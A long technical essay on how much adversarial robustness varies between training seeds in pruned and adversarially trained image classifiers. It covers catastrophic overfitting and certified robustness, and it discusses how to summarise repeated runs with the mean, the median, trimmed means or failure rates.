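With the values above, if training a dense network takes 100 times as much compute as pruning it, the best choice is to prune each network five times. That ratio might suit a data-free method, but HYDRA's is much lower. Sehwag and colleagues report 100 passes through the training data for the dense network, 20 for the pruning step and 100 for fine-tuning, so pruning a network takes more compute than training it. The formula then gives a value below one, so the experimenter should prune each network once. If every pass takes the same compute, training one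 network and pruning it ten times takes 1,300 passes, while training five networks and pruning each once takes 1,100. In the invented example, using five networks would cut the standard error from about 2 points to about 1.

### Varying many sources at once

It may seem more careful to change one thing at a time and hold the rest constant. For finding out where variation comes from, that is the right approach. For estimating how well a method performs in general, Bouthillier and colleagues show that it makes the average less reliable. Runs that share a data split, a set of initial weights or a set of training settings all inherit the same good or bad luck, so their results are correlated. If σ² is the variance of a single run and ρ the average correlation between two runs, then for *k* runs

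$$\text{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

As *k* grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρσ². For the ten prunings of one network in the example above, σ² is 4 + 1 = 5 and ρ is 4/5, which again gives a variance of 4.1. Ten independent runs would have a variance of 0.5. The ten prunings are therefore worth about 5/4.1 ≈ 1.2 independent runs, and no number of prunings would be worth more than 1.25.

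Bouthillier and colleagues measured the same effect on five tasks: two with images, two with text and one in which a small network predicts how protein fragments bind. To compare the sources of variation, they re-seeded each source 200 times while keeping the others fixed. Re-drawing the data caused the most variance. New initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as a new order of training examples.

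They then examined how the quality of an average over up to 100 runs depended on what varied between the runs. They compared each average with an ideal experiment that re-draws everything in each run and also repeats the search for good training settings.

| What the runs re-drew | Number of ideal runs they were worth at most |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | about 2, on the most favourable task |
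| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except the search for settings | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

The first row describes what the paper calls the predominant approach in the literature. Re-drawing everything except the training settings takes no more computing time than re-drawing only the initial weights, since both require the same number of trainings. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, while a hundred ideal runs took 1,070, or 51 times as long. On some tasks the faster method was nearly as good as the ideal one, but on others it was still only as informative as a couple of ideal runs, because all its runs shared one set of training settings.

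None of the five tasks involved pruning or attacks, so the ranking of the sources could differ for robust accuracy. The argument about correlation doesn't depend on the ranking, though. It applies whenever runs share something that affects the result and would differ for the next user of the method.

In a much larger study of 186 experiments with 100 runs each, Coakley and Gundersen changed only the seed, on the grounds that all sources of variation have similar effects and that these effects are not additive. Other measurements support this reasoning for the random choices within training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a small language model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied, although each figure comes from just five models. *The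 FID Lottery* (2026) reports a similar result for an image generator with three sources of randomness in training. The variances from varying each source alone add up to about 1.3 times the variance from varying all three together.

A single seed that controls every random choice in training may therefore be enough for that stage. It can't replace a new data split or a new hyperparameter search, and in a pruning study it can't replace a new dense network if the script loads the same saved one every time. Experimenters also shouldn't measure each source separately and add up the variances to get a total.

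### Systems that still vary after training

Some systems give random outputs even when their weights are fixed. Randomised smoothing, a defence that Sehwag and colleagues also tested on pruned networks, adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. They used 10,000 copies per image to calculate certified robustness. Language models often choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. *The FID Lottery* separates this noise from training noise in image generators, and robustness studies can do the same by adding a third level to the design. If the experimenter runs the whole test *m* times on each pruned network, the variance of the mean gains a third term, σ²_sample/(abm), where σ_sample is the standard deviation between tests of the same network. As with prunings, repeating tests on one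 network gives no information about other networks. How to combine the *m* outputs for each input depends on the attacker. The average is appropriate for an attacker who gets one attempt. If the attacker can retry until an attempt succeeds, the evaluator should treat the outputs like restarts, count the input as a failure if any output fails, and state how many attempts the test allowed.

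## How much robustness varies between runs

Repeating an attack on a trained network rarely changes its robust accuracy by more than a few hundredths of a percentage point. Retraining the network typically changes it by 0.1 to 2 points, but in some experiments, networks that differ only in their seed end up tens of points apart.

### Repeating only the attack

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, introduced a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is partly random because it uses random starting points and one of its four attacks, Square Attack, searches at random. To measure the effect of this randomness, they evaluated four networks with four seeds each.

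| Dataset | Limit on the change | Clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 89.48% | 62.82% | 0.016 | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 91.79% | 78.80% | 0.000 | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 60.38% | 28.84% | 0.018 | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 52.92% | 25.31% | 0.010 | 1.6 hours |

The CIFAR test sets contain 10,000 images, so each image accounts for 0.01 points of accuracy and the largest spread in the table is about two images. The software had a larger effect than the seed. On ImageNet, different versions of the same programming libraries changed a single network's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or eight of the 5,000 images.

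In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) ran nine attacks three times each on nine networks, one of them from the HYDRA pruning project. AutoAttack results varied by at most 0.02 points and PGD results by at most 0.04. The team calls these figures variances but discusses them as percentages, which suggests they are standard deviations. The variation grew when the team added random noise to every input before classifying it, reaching 0.35 points for one attack.

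For most comparisons of pruning methods, one AutoAttack evaluation per network is enough, and spare computing time is better used to train more networks. The small spread between evaluations shows only that the attack is repeatable, since four evaluations can all miss the same adversarial examples.

### Repeating adversarial training

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, trained the same architecture five times on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. Unusually, they list every run:

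| Accuracy (%) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, all classes | 46.13 | 46.57 | 46.47 | 46.59 | 46.01 | 0.27 |
| PGD, all classes | 22.42 | 22.23 | 22.27 | 22.12 | 22.52 | 0.15 |
| Clean, ten rarest classes | 38.9 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 0.68 |
| PGD, ten rarest classes | 17.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 0.11 |

Readers can check from the list that the paper's main results came from run 1, which had the second-highest PGD accuracy of the five. The choice of run hardly matters here, because using the average instead reduces the method's lead over its nearest rival only from 0.57 to 0.46 points.

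Other studies found somewhat larger spreads. *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports standard deviations of up to 0.83 points under attack across four training runs for each of two methods on CIFAR-10. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports spreads of 0.2 to 0.7 points across three runs per method, under attacks that change only a few pixels.

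Fewer studies have measured this variation directly in pruned networks. Dangarikar and Merkel's five-run MNIST experiment covers adversarially trained networks at five levels of pruning, from none to 80%, with new random starting weights for every run.

| Study | Runs per setting | Standard deviation, clean | Standard deviation, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 5 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
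| *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* | 3 | not given | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* | 4 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.29 to 0.83 |
| Dangarikar and Merkel | 5 | 0.12 to 0.19 | 0.68 to 1.54 |

In the last study, robust accuracy varied roughly four to twelve times as much as clean accuracy. Its standard deviation under PGD was 0.92 points without pruning and 1.27 to 1.52 points with it. A standard deviation from five runs is very uncertain, so differences of this size could easily be chance and are only weak evidence that pruning makes results less predictable.

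*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) makes the widest comparison. It covers 21 methods of adversarial training, most of them designed to save time, and uses the same architecture, settings and three seeds for each. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was 0.08 points for ordinary PGD training, and the median across the 21 methods was 0.22 points. It was below one point for 17 methods, and 1.55, 2.19, 5.33 and 25.27 points for the other four.

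For most of these methods, clean accuracy varied more than robust accuracy. With N-FGSM, for example, the spread was 2.34 points for clean accuracy and 0.41 for robust accuracy. This is probably because Pan and Yao saved the network repeatedly during each run and kept the version with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, which would even out robust accuracy between runs but not clean accuracy. Choosing final networks by clean accuracy may produce the opposite pattern, so readers who compare the two spreads need to know how the final networks were chosen.

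### Repeating ordinary training

Many pruning studies start from networks that have had no adversarial training. Guo and colleagues trained ten dense networks per architecture before pruning them, and report results for two small MNIST networks. The convolutional network, LeNet-5, had a clean accuracy of 99.11 ± 0.04% and an accuracy under FGSM of 73.9 ± 1.9%. The fully connected network, LeNet-300-100, had a clean accuracy of 98.20 ± 0.07% and an accuracy under FGSM of 28.6 ± 1.1%. In percentage points, accuracy under attack varied 47 times as much as clean accuracy for LeNet-5 and 16 times as much for LeNet-300-100.

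The paper's main text doesn't define the ± sign. It most naturally means the standard deviation across the ten networks. If it were the standard error of their mean, the standard deviation would be about three times the reported figure, or roughly six points for LeNet-5 under FGSM.

In the same paper, Guo and colleagues also trained ten linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values, to tell ones from sevens. DeepFool needed an average change of 2.010 ± 0.002 to flip a prediction, a spread of about 0.1% of the mean. For LeNet-5 it needed 2.78 ± 0.15, a spread of more than 5%. Training a linear classifier has essentially one best solution, so different random starts lead to nearly the same weights. A deep network can reach the same clean accuracy with many different sets of weights, and ordinary training does not favour the sets that resist attack.

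### Certified robustness across ten seeds

The largest spread among networks that all trained normally comes from Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small four-layer networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and stopped each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on the first 100 test images for up to five minutes each, and counted an image as not certified if the verifier found no proof of robustness in that time.

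They repeated the experiment on a dataset from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, this time stopping training at 84% accuracy. The task is to decide whether a photograph of the surface of Mars contains frost. They also split the 100 images into two halves and calculated the correlation between the networks' results on each half. A correlation of 1 means that both halves give the same ranking of the networks and the same relative differences between them, and 0 means that the results on the two halves are unrelated.

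| Dataset | Budget ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.46 |
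| Mars Frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars Frost. The best and worst MNIST networks differed by 83 points in certified robustness, even though their clean accuracy was nearly the same.

Le and Cao stress that certified robustness varied 360 to 500 times as much as accuracy on MNIST. Stopping every network at the same test accuracy exaggerates that ratio by keeping the accuracies close together. It may also widen the spread in robustness, since some networks probably needed longer training to reach the threshold. Some of the spread may also reflect how hard each network is to verify within five minutes rather than how robust it is. Even together, these effects are far too small to account for a spread of 29 points.

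### Why robustness can vary more than accuracy

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions by predicted class, and the borders between these regions are its decision boundary. Let d be the distance from an input to the nearest point on this boundary. If d is greater than the perturbation budget ε, no change within the budget alters the prediction. True robust accuracy is therefore the share of inputs that are classified correctly and have d greater than ε.

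Now suppose that training with another seed moves the boundary slightly, so that all the distances change by δ. The only inputs whose outcome flips are those whose distance was already close to ε. If f(ε) is the density of inputs at that distance, the change in robust accuracy R is approximately

$$\Delta R(\varepsilon)\approx f(\varepsilon)\,\delta$$

Clean accuracy is robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of zero. Training pushes most inputs away from the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary between runs changes few clean predictions. At a moderate budget, many inputs may lie at a distance from the boundary close to the budget, and the same shift then changes whether many attacks succeed. At a very large budget, attacks already succeed on nearly every input, so the shift has little effect.

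The MNIST figures from Le and Cao fit this account, although the paper doesn't propose it. Between budgets of 0.006 and 0.008, average certified robustness fell from 81.6% to 22.3%, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A shift of roughly 0.001 in the distances, a seventh of the middle budget, is therefore enough to produce a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The true shift may be smaller, because averaging ten networks flattens the curve. The spread was also largest at the budget where about half the inputs were certified.

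The shift must affect many inputs in the same direction. If each input's outcome changed independently from seed to seed, most of the changes would cancel out, and the standard deviation over 100 inputs could not exceed 5 points. On MNIST it was four to six times that limit. On Mars Frost, at the four budgets from 0.0005 to 0.0008, it was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, close to what independent changes could produce, so a new seed there seems mostly to change which inputs are certified, with less effect on how many. The account also fits Mars Frost less well because the largest spread occurred at the largest budget, where 39% of inputs were certified, rather than at the budget where the certified share was closest to half.

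*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) trained ordinary and adversarially robust MNIST networks with five seeds each and measured the size of the changes that fooled them. This size varied less between seeds for a given image than between images for a given seed. Some images are therefore close to the decision boundary whatever the seed. The smaller differences between seeds can still change whether an attack succeeds on many images when a large share of them have distances from the boundary close to the attack's perturbation budget.

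A similar pattern appears when the damage is to the weights rather than the inputs. Dangarikar and Merkel imitated faulty hardware by setting random weights in their trained networks to zero. Without faults, the unpruned networks had an average clean accuracy of 98.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. With 40% of the weights faulty, the average was 70.4% and the standard deviation 31.1 points. With 80% faulty, every network was close to guessing and the standard deviation had fallen to 0.4 points. The results again varied most when some networks still worked and others had failed.

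Pruning studies often report the sparsity at which a network still has half of its original robustness, as Meng and colleagues did. Results may vary most near that sparsity, so a spread measured on the dense or lightly pruned network could greatly understate the variation between runs there.

Adversarially trained networks vary less, even at moderate robustness. Most of those in Pan and Yao's benchmark withstood AutoAttack on 40% to 50% of images, yet their results usually differed by only a few tenths of a point between runs. Adversarial training directly penalises errors at the chosen perturbation budget, which probably keeps robust accuracy stable, much as ordinary training does for clean accuracy.

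The amount of variation also depends on how robustness is measured. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) compares networks that use randomised smoothing by their average certified radius, the average size of change that the certificate covers, with misclassified inputs counting as zero. Over five seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.5% of the mean on MNIST and between 0.5% and 4% on CIFAR-10. This average has no threshold for inputs to cross, so a small shift in the distances changes it only slightly. If the MNIST distances in the previous experiment shifted by about a seventh, their average would also vary by about a seventh, whereas the certified share at ε = 0.007 varied by more than half of its mean. A seventh is still much more than the 4% or less found with smoothing, which suggests that the type of training also affects the variation.

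### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

Le and Cao object to training ten networks and keeping the most robust, even when the spread is this large. They argue that this treats the seed as a setting to tune, and that a network that does well on one test set may not do well on another. The correlations between the halves of their test set are evidence about the second objection.

On MNIST, the seeds that gave the best scores on the first 50 images also gave the best scores on the other 50, with correlations of at least 0.97 between the two halves. On Mars Frost at ε = 0.0006, the correlation was only 0.31. If both halves have the same spread, a network that scores ten points above average on one half should score about three points above average on the other.

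These correlations are based on only ten networks. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.40 to 0.79 for the value of 0.31, so the differences in correlation between the Mars Frost budgets may be largely due to chance. The contrast with MNIST is better supported, because the interval for even the lowest MNIST correlation starts at about 0.86.

The correlations also help to judge whether 100 inputs are too few. If r is the correlation between two halves, 2r/(1 + r) estimates the share of the variance over all 100 inputs that reflects lasting differences between the networks. For MNIST at ε = 0.007 the share is 99%, so testing more images of the same kind would hardly reduce the spread. For Mars Frost at ε = 0.0006 it is 47%, so about half of the variance depends on which 100 images were used.

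Choosing the best seed is easier to defend than Le and Cao suggest. A company that will deploy only one network can reasonably train ten, choose the most robust on one set of inputs, and report its robustness on a fresh set. This would have worked very well in the MNIST experiment. But it would be a mistake to report the chosen network's score on the inputs used to select it, or to present that score as typical of the training method.

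### What the spread says about published improvements

Le and Cao surveyed eleven papers, published between 2019 and 2026, that propose ways to improve certified robustness. None reported a confidence interval. The largest improvement in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, smaller than the largest standard deviations in the new experiments, which were 28.9 points on MNIST and 11.8 on Mars Frost. They conclude that such improvements are "likely no larger than the stddev, making such results unconvincing".

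To allow for the small number of seeds, they used a chi-square test, which checks whether the true standard deviation exceeds a given value. The MNIST spread passed easily. The Mars Frost spread was significantly larger than 8.5 points, the second-largest improvement in the survey (p = 0.046), but not significantly larger than 9.85 (p = 0.17). However, the Mars Frost test uses the largest of six standard deviations, and the other five were 6.3 points or less. Selecting the largest makes the p-value too low, and the result at 8.5 points would probably not be significant after correcting for this.

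The more serious problem is that the test compares the wrong quantities. The standard deviation describes how much single networks differ, while the size of an improvement needs to be compared with the uncertainty of the difference between two methods. If both methods have a standard deviation of s and the authors train n networks with each, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

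$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With a run-to-run standard deviation s of 11.8 points, the standard error of the difference between two methods' means is 16.7 points for one network per method and 5.3 points for ten. With enough runs, an improvement smaller than s can therefore be distinguished from run-to-run variation. With only one run per method, s understates the uncertainty in the difference.

The value of s should also be estimated from the methods used in the surveyed papers, which aim to improve certified robustness. Le and Cao measured it on networks with ordinary training, which does not optimize for certifiability. The MNIST budgets were also tiny. The adversarially trained networks of Dangarikar and Merkel were tested with a budget more than forty times as large, and their results varied by only one or two points, although these were measured with attacks rather than a verifier. The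 smoothing study mentioned above re-ran SmoothAdv, a smoothing method introduced in one of the surveyed papers, with five seeds. Its average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.701 with a standard deviation of 0.015, or about 2% of the mean. At least for this method, there is no sign of the extreme variation seen on MNIST, though the measure is different.

The study shows that networks with nearly identical clean accuracy may not be similarly robust, and that a single network with ordinary training can be very unrepresentative at a fixed budget. This matters for pruning research because many experiments start from networks trained this way. The study doesn't show that the eleven improvements are illusory, but without repeated runs, readers of the eleven papers can't tell whether s was 0.5 points or 15.

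### Runs that collapse

The spreads of 5.33 and 25.27 points in the benchmark by Pan and Yao probably have another cause, catastrophic overfitting. FGSM takes a single step, so adversarial training with it is much faster than with PGD (33 minutes compared with 116 in the benchmark), but it sometimes fails. Partway through training, robustness to PGD falls to almost nothing, while the network continues to resist FGSM.

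Wong, Rice and Kolter described the problem in 2020 and proposed starting each FGSM attack from a random point. *SORA* (2026) credits them with showing that this can prevent the collapse. Also in 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which penalises the network when its gradients at neighbouring points differ in direction. FGSM relies on a single gradient, so it finds the worst nearby input less reliably when the gradients change direction quickly.

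Neither remedy has fully solved the problem. In the 2026 benchmark, FGSM with random starts had an average AutoAttack accuracy of 43.1% on CIFAR-10, with a spread of 5.33 points. GradAlign averaged 48.0% with a spread of only 0.62 points, but it took 94 minutes, which cancels most of the time saved.

The standard deviation of 25.27 is for ELLE, another method for preventing the collapse, which averaged 32.5% against AutoAttack. The benchmark's summary doesn't list the three runs, but the mean and standard deviation allow an estimate. If two of the runs had similar results, those two were at about 47% and the third was at about 3%, so none was close to the average. The same calculation for PGD with 50 steps gives about 52% for two runs and 37% for the third. If the same run was lowest in both cases, that network appeared moderately robust against PGD but had almost no robustness against AutoAttack.

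Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, observed the collapse in all three seeds of plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, between the 19th and 21st pass through the training data. In one run, accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass. In a repeat with more frequent measurements, most of the fall took only 75 batches of training images. Over the 100 batches around the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Robust accuracy even rose to 86% when measured with a weak, three-step PGD attack.

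Pan attributes this to the weights drifting in a direction that barely affects the training loss. To test this, he moved the weights step by step from a running average, which was still robust, to their values after the collapse. Along the way, the training loss changed by at most 7.5% while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared, so training had almost no signal that could bring the weights back. The images that the healthy network had classified by the narrowest margin tended to lose their robustness first, and in a second training run the images lost it in a partly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48). This would be expected if a moving decision boundary reaches the nearest inputs first.

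*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead explains catastrophic overfitting by comparing it to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network later responds to it instead of the rest of the image. In this explanation, the FGSM perturbations act as the planted pattern, and the network overfits to them. The two explanations may be compatible, since one describes how the weights move and the other describes what the network learns.

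The runs fall into two groups, those that collapse and those that don't. When Pan tested his own faster training method, two of four seeds collapsed. The other two had nearly the same AutoAttack accuracy, averaging 50.7%, while the average over all four was 29.1%. A standard deviation describes such results poorly, and the mean and median can be far apart.

A small spread in the final results can also hide the fact that training collapsed in every run. In the benchmark, plain FGSM training has a spread of only 0.30 points, although it collapsed in every run that Pan examined under the same protocol. The protocol keeps the best version of the network from each run, which in these cases probably dates from before the collapse. A pruning study that fine-tunes with FGSM faces the same risk in every run, so it should track PGD accuracy throughout and test the final network with a stronger attack.

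Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best value. With this safeguard, none of the four seeds collapsed, and AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.5% with a standard deviation of 0.20. Pan notes that four successes are still consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Pan also reports that adding code to take extra measurements during training changed which seeds collapsed, because the code used up some of the random numbers.

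## Choosing between the median, the mean and the worst run

Ten runs produce ten numbers, and most papers report only one or two figures to summarise them. If the runs turn out much alike, the choice of summary hardly matters. It matters a good deal when one of them collapses, as in this invented set of robust accuracies (in %):

12.3, 41.2, 43.0, 44.1, 44.6, 45.0, 45.4, 45.7, 46.1, 46.5

The mean is 41.4, but eight of the ten runs scored higher. The median is 44.8. One run raises the standard deviation from 1.7 points to 10.3.

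### The median of ten runs

The median of ten runs is the average of the fifth and sixth in ranked order, here 44.6 and 45.0. If the lowest run had scored 0 or 40 instead of 12.3, the median would still be 44.8.

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the largest share of the results that could take any value at all without carrying the summary arbitrarily far. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, give the formula for the median of *n* results, where the half-brackets mean rounding down:

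$$\epsilon_n=\frac{\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor}{n}$$

For ten runs, the median's breakdown point is 4/10, while the mean's is always 0. Robust accuracy can't go below 0 or above 100%, so no summary of it can move arbitrarily far, but the practical meaning is the same. If four runs go badly wrong in the same direction, the fifth and sixth ranked results still come from the six sound runs, so the median can fall no lower than the average of the two lowest sound runs.

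The median also doesn't assume that results scatter evenly above and below it. Robust accuracy is probably skewed, since a failed run can land far below the usual level and a lucky one rarely lands far above it. The mean then lies below the median. According to the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, there is no obvious answer to which of the two is more meaningful for skewed data.

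Müller (2000) proposed replacing means with medians, or reporting both, when comparing results from different measurement laboratories, because outliers make means unstable. An outlier in that setting is probably an error, since the laboratories measure the same object and are all trying to find one true value. In pruning studies, an outlying run may be an accurate measurement of a bad network, so it is safer to report the median alongside the mean than in place of it.

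### What the median costs

If the results follow a normal distribution, the mean is a more precise estimate than the median. The median's efficiency is the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the median, which is 2/π, or about 64%, in large samples. Park and colleagues simulated ten million samples of each size up to 100 and found an efficiency of 72% for ten results. The standard error of the median is therefore about 18% larger than that of the mean for ten runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, the standard error is 0.37 points for the median and 0.32 points for the mean.

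If results are roughly normal, a median needs about 14 runs to be as precise as the mean of ten. Under that assumption, the fifteen-round medians in the preprint by Meng and colleagues were about as precise as ten-round means would have been.

The simulations also show a small advantage for even numbers of runs. The efficiency is 67% for nine runs, 72% for ten and 66% for eleven, because the median of an even number of runs averages the two middle results instead of using only one. An eleventh run reduces the variance of the median by less than 1%.

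The median becomes more efficient than the mean when extreme results are common enough. Cook illustrates this in *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median* with the Student t distribution, a family of bell-shaped curves whose tails grow thicker as the degrees of freedom fall. In large samples, the median is more efficient below a threshold that lies between four and five degrees of freedom. Ten runs are too few to tell which side of that threshold an experiment falls on.

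Subtracting one median from another can also give a different result from taking the median of the differences, which doesn't happen with means. Suppose three runs have clean accuracies of 80, 85 and 95% and, in the same order, robust accuracies of 20, 45 and 50%. The medians are 85 and 45%, a difference of 40 points, but the drops within the runs are 60, 40 and 45 points, with a median of 45. To report the typical loss under attack, an author should calculate the loss for each run first and then take the median.

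### Trimmed means and other compromises

A trimmed mean drops the same number of results from each end and averages the rest. An online statistics text, *Chapter 2 Summaries of Data*, has an example with ten values, the two largest being 132 and 1,000. The ordinary mean is 149, higher than nine of the ten values. Dropping two values from each end gives a trimmed mean of 54.5, close to the median of 51.5. In the invented set of robust accuracies, the same trimming leaves the middle six runs, which have a mean of 44.6.

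The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is the median of the averages of all pairs of runs, including each run paired with itself. Ten runs give 55 averages, which a computer can calculate in a moment.

| Summary of ten runs | Invented data | Wild runs it withstands | Efficiency for normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 41.4 | 0 | 100% |
| Hodges–Lehmann estimate | 44.6 | 3 | 93% |
| Mean of the middle six | 44.6 | 2 | 88% |
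| Median | 44.8 | 4 | 72% |

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is better than the trimmed mean on both counts, but few readers of machine-learning papers will know it. The median is the easiest to explain and tolerates the most outliers. For a study with ten well-behaved runs, any of the four would do.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) popularised a trimmed mean in reinforcement learning. It criticises the field for comparing single summary scores, such as the median, and ignoring the uncertainty that comes from having few training runs. In this literature, the median is taken across tasks rather than runs. Researchers average the runs on each task, such as a video game in a benchmark, and then take the median of those averages. A system could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median.

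Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. It is less resistant to outliers than the median but more statistically efficient. With ten runs of a single experiment, a quarter is two and a half runs, which common software rounds down to two, so the result is the mean of the middle six.

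Their objection to the median doesn't apply directly to repeated runs of one pruning experiment. A zero in their setting usually means that the system can't play a game, whereas in a pruning study it means that a run failed. The discarded quarters of a pruning study are the unluckiest and luckiest runs, rather than mostly the hardest and easiest games, as is probably the case in a pooled benchmark.

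### Finding out what the 12.3 is

No formula can determine whether the 12.3 is valid. It could come from a bug. If the script loaded the wrong weights or failed to rescale the pixel values, for example, clean accuracy will usually look wrong as well. After fixing the bug, the experimenter should repeat the run with the same seed and accept the new result, whatever it is. The other nine runs need the same check, because the bug may have affected some of them less visibly.

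The worst run could also be the result of a mistake in the attack settings. If that run used twice the intended perturbation budget, robust accuracy would drop while clean accuracy stayed normal. Attacking the saved network again with the settings from another run will reveal this. An attack that doesn't work properly makes the network look too robust, so a surprisingly good run deserves the same scrutiny, though experimenters are less likely to give it.

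If the low result passes these checks, the method produced a bad network. Catastrophic overfitting during fine-tuning is one known cause. The run belongs in the results even if nobody can explain its low score. Deleting the 12.3 would raise the mean to 44.6 and cut the standard deviation from 10.3 to 1.7, making the method look better and more dependable than it is.

Automatic rules for spotting outliers work badly on so few runs. A popular one flags any result more than three standard deviations from the mean. But the outlier itself inflates the standard deviation, and among *n* results none can lie further from the mean than

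$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

standard deviations. For ten runs the limit is 2.85, so the rule can never flag anything. The 12.3 is 2.81 standard deviations below the mean, almost as far as it is possible to be.

The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the runs from their own median, is a better measure. Here it is 1.1 points, or 1.6 after multiplying by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation for normal data. The 12.3 result is about 20 times that far from the median, which is a good reason to investigate it, but not to delete it.

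### When several runs collapse

The median's resistance becomes a weakness when the wild runs are genuine. Suppose that a sound run always reaches 45% and a collapsed one scores 0:

| Collapsed runs out of ten | Median | Mean of the middle six | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| 3 | 45 | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
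| 6 | 0 | 15 | 18 |

With four collapses, the median is the same as for a method that never collapses. With five, it is 22.5, which no run produced. The median of Pan's four seeds, two of which collapsed, would also have been a value that no run produced. A mean of 27 doesn't describe any run either, but the mean falls by 4.5 points with every collapse, so a reader can at least see that something went wrong.

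If each run has a 30% chance of collapsing, about 85% of ten-run studies would still report a median of 45. At a 50% chance, about three in eight studies of the same method would report 45, three in eight would report 0, and a quarter would report 22.5.

A mean is of little use here without its standard deviation. Dangarikar and Merkel found a mean of 70.4% and a standard deviation of 31.1 points for five networks with faulty weights. Four networks at about 84% and one at 15% would fit those figures, but so would three at 93% and two at 36%. The standard deviation shows that the networks behaved very differently, but readers would need a list of the runs to see how many failed.

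### When a security claim needs the worst run or the failure rate

Robust accuracy measures performance under a worst-case attack, but the attacker usually doesn't choose the training seed, so there is often no reason to assume the worst seed as well. A researcher who wants to know whether one pruning criterion tends to preserve more robustness than another can reasonably use the mean or the median.

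The median is not enough for someone who has to rely on a single network. Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021), most of them at BMW, write in *BreakingBED*, a study of attacks on compressed networks, that safety-critical systems in autonomous vehicles maintain "zero-tolerance" for potential threats to functional safety. A median can't show that a network meets that standard, because about half of the networks made the same way will be less robust than it suggests.

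The more useful figure is the failure rate, the share of runs that fall below an acceptable accuracy threshold. The experimenter has to set the threshold before seeing the results, because anyone who sets it afterwards can choose the failure rate. In the invented set, one run in ten fails if the threshold is 40%, and three in ten fail if it is 43.5%.

How much the failure rate matters depends on how people will use the method. If a company tests every network with a strong attack before release, it can redo any run that collapses, and the typical robustness of the networks that pass matters more. Without such tests, the risk grows with the number of people who prune their own copies. If 2% of prunings collapse and 50 customers each prune one network, there is a 64% chance that at least one network collapses, and an attacker who can probe all 50 will find it.

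Reporting the worst run is simpler and needs no limit, but the worst run tends to get worse as the number of runs grows. For normally distributed results, it lies on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean with five runs, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. Comparing one method's worst of five runs with another's worst of ten would therefore favour the first, so the worst run is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

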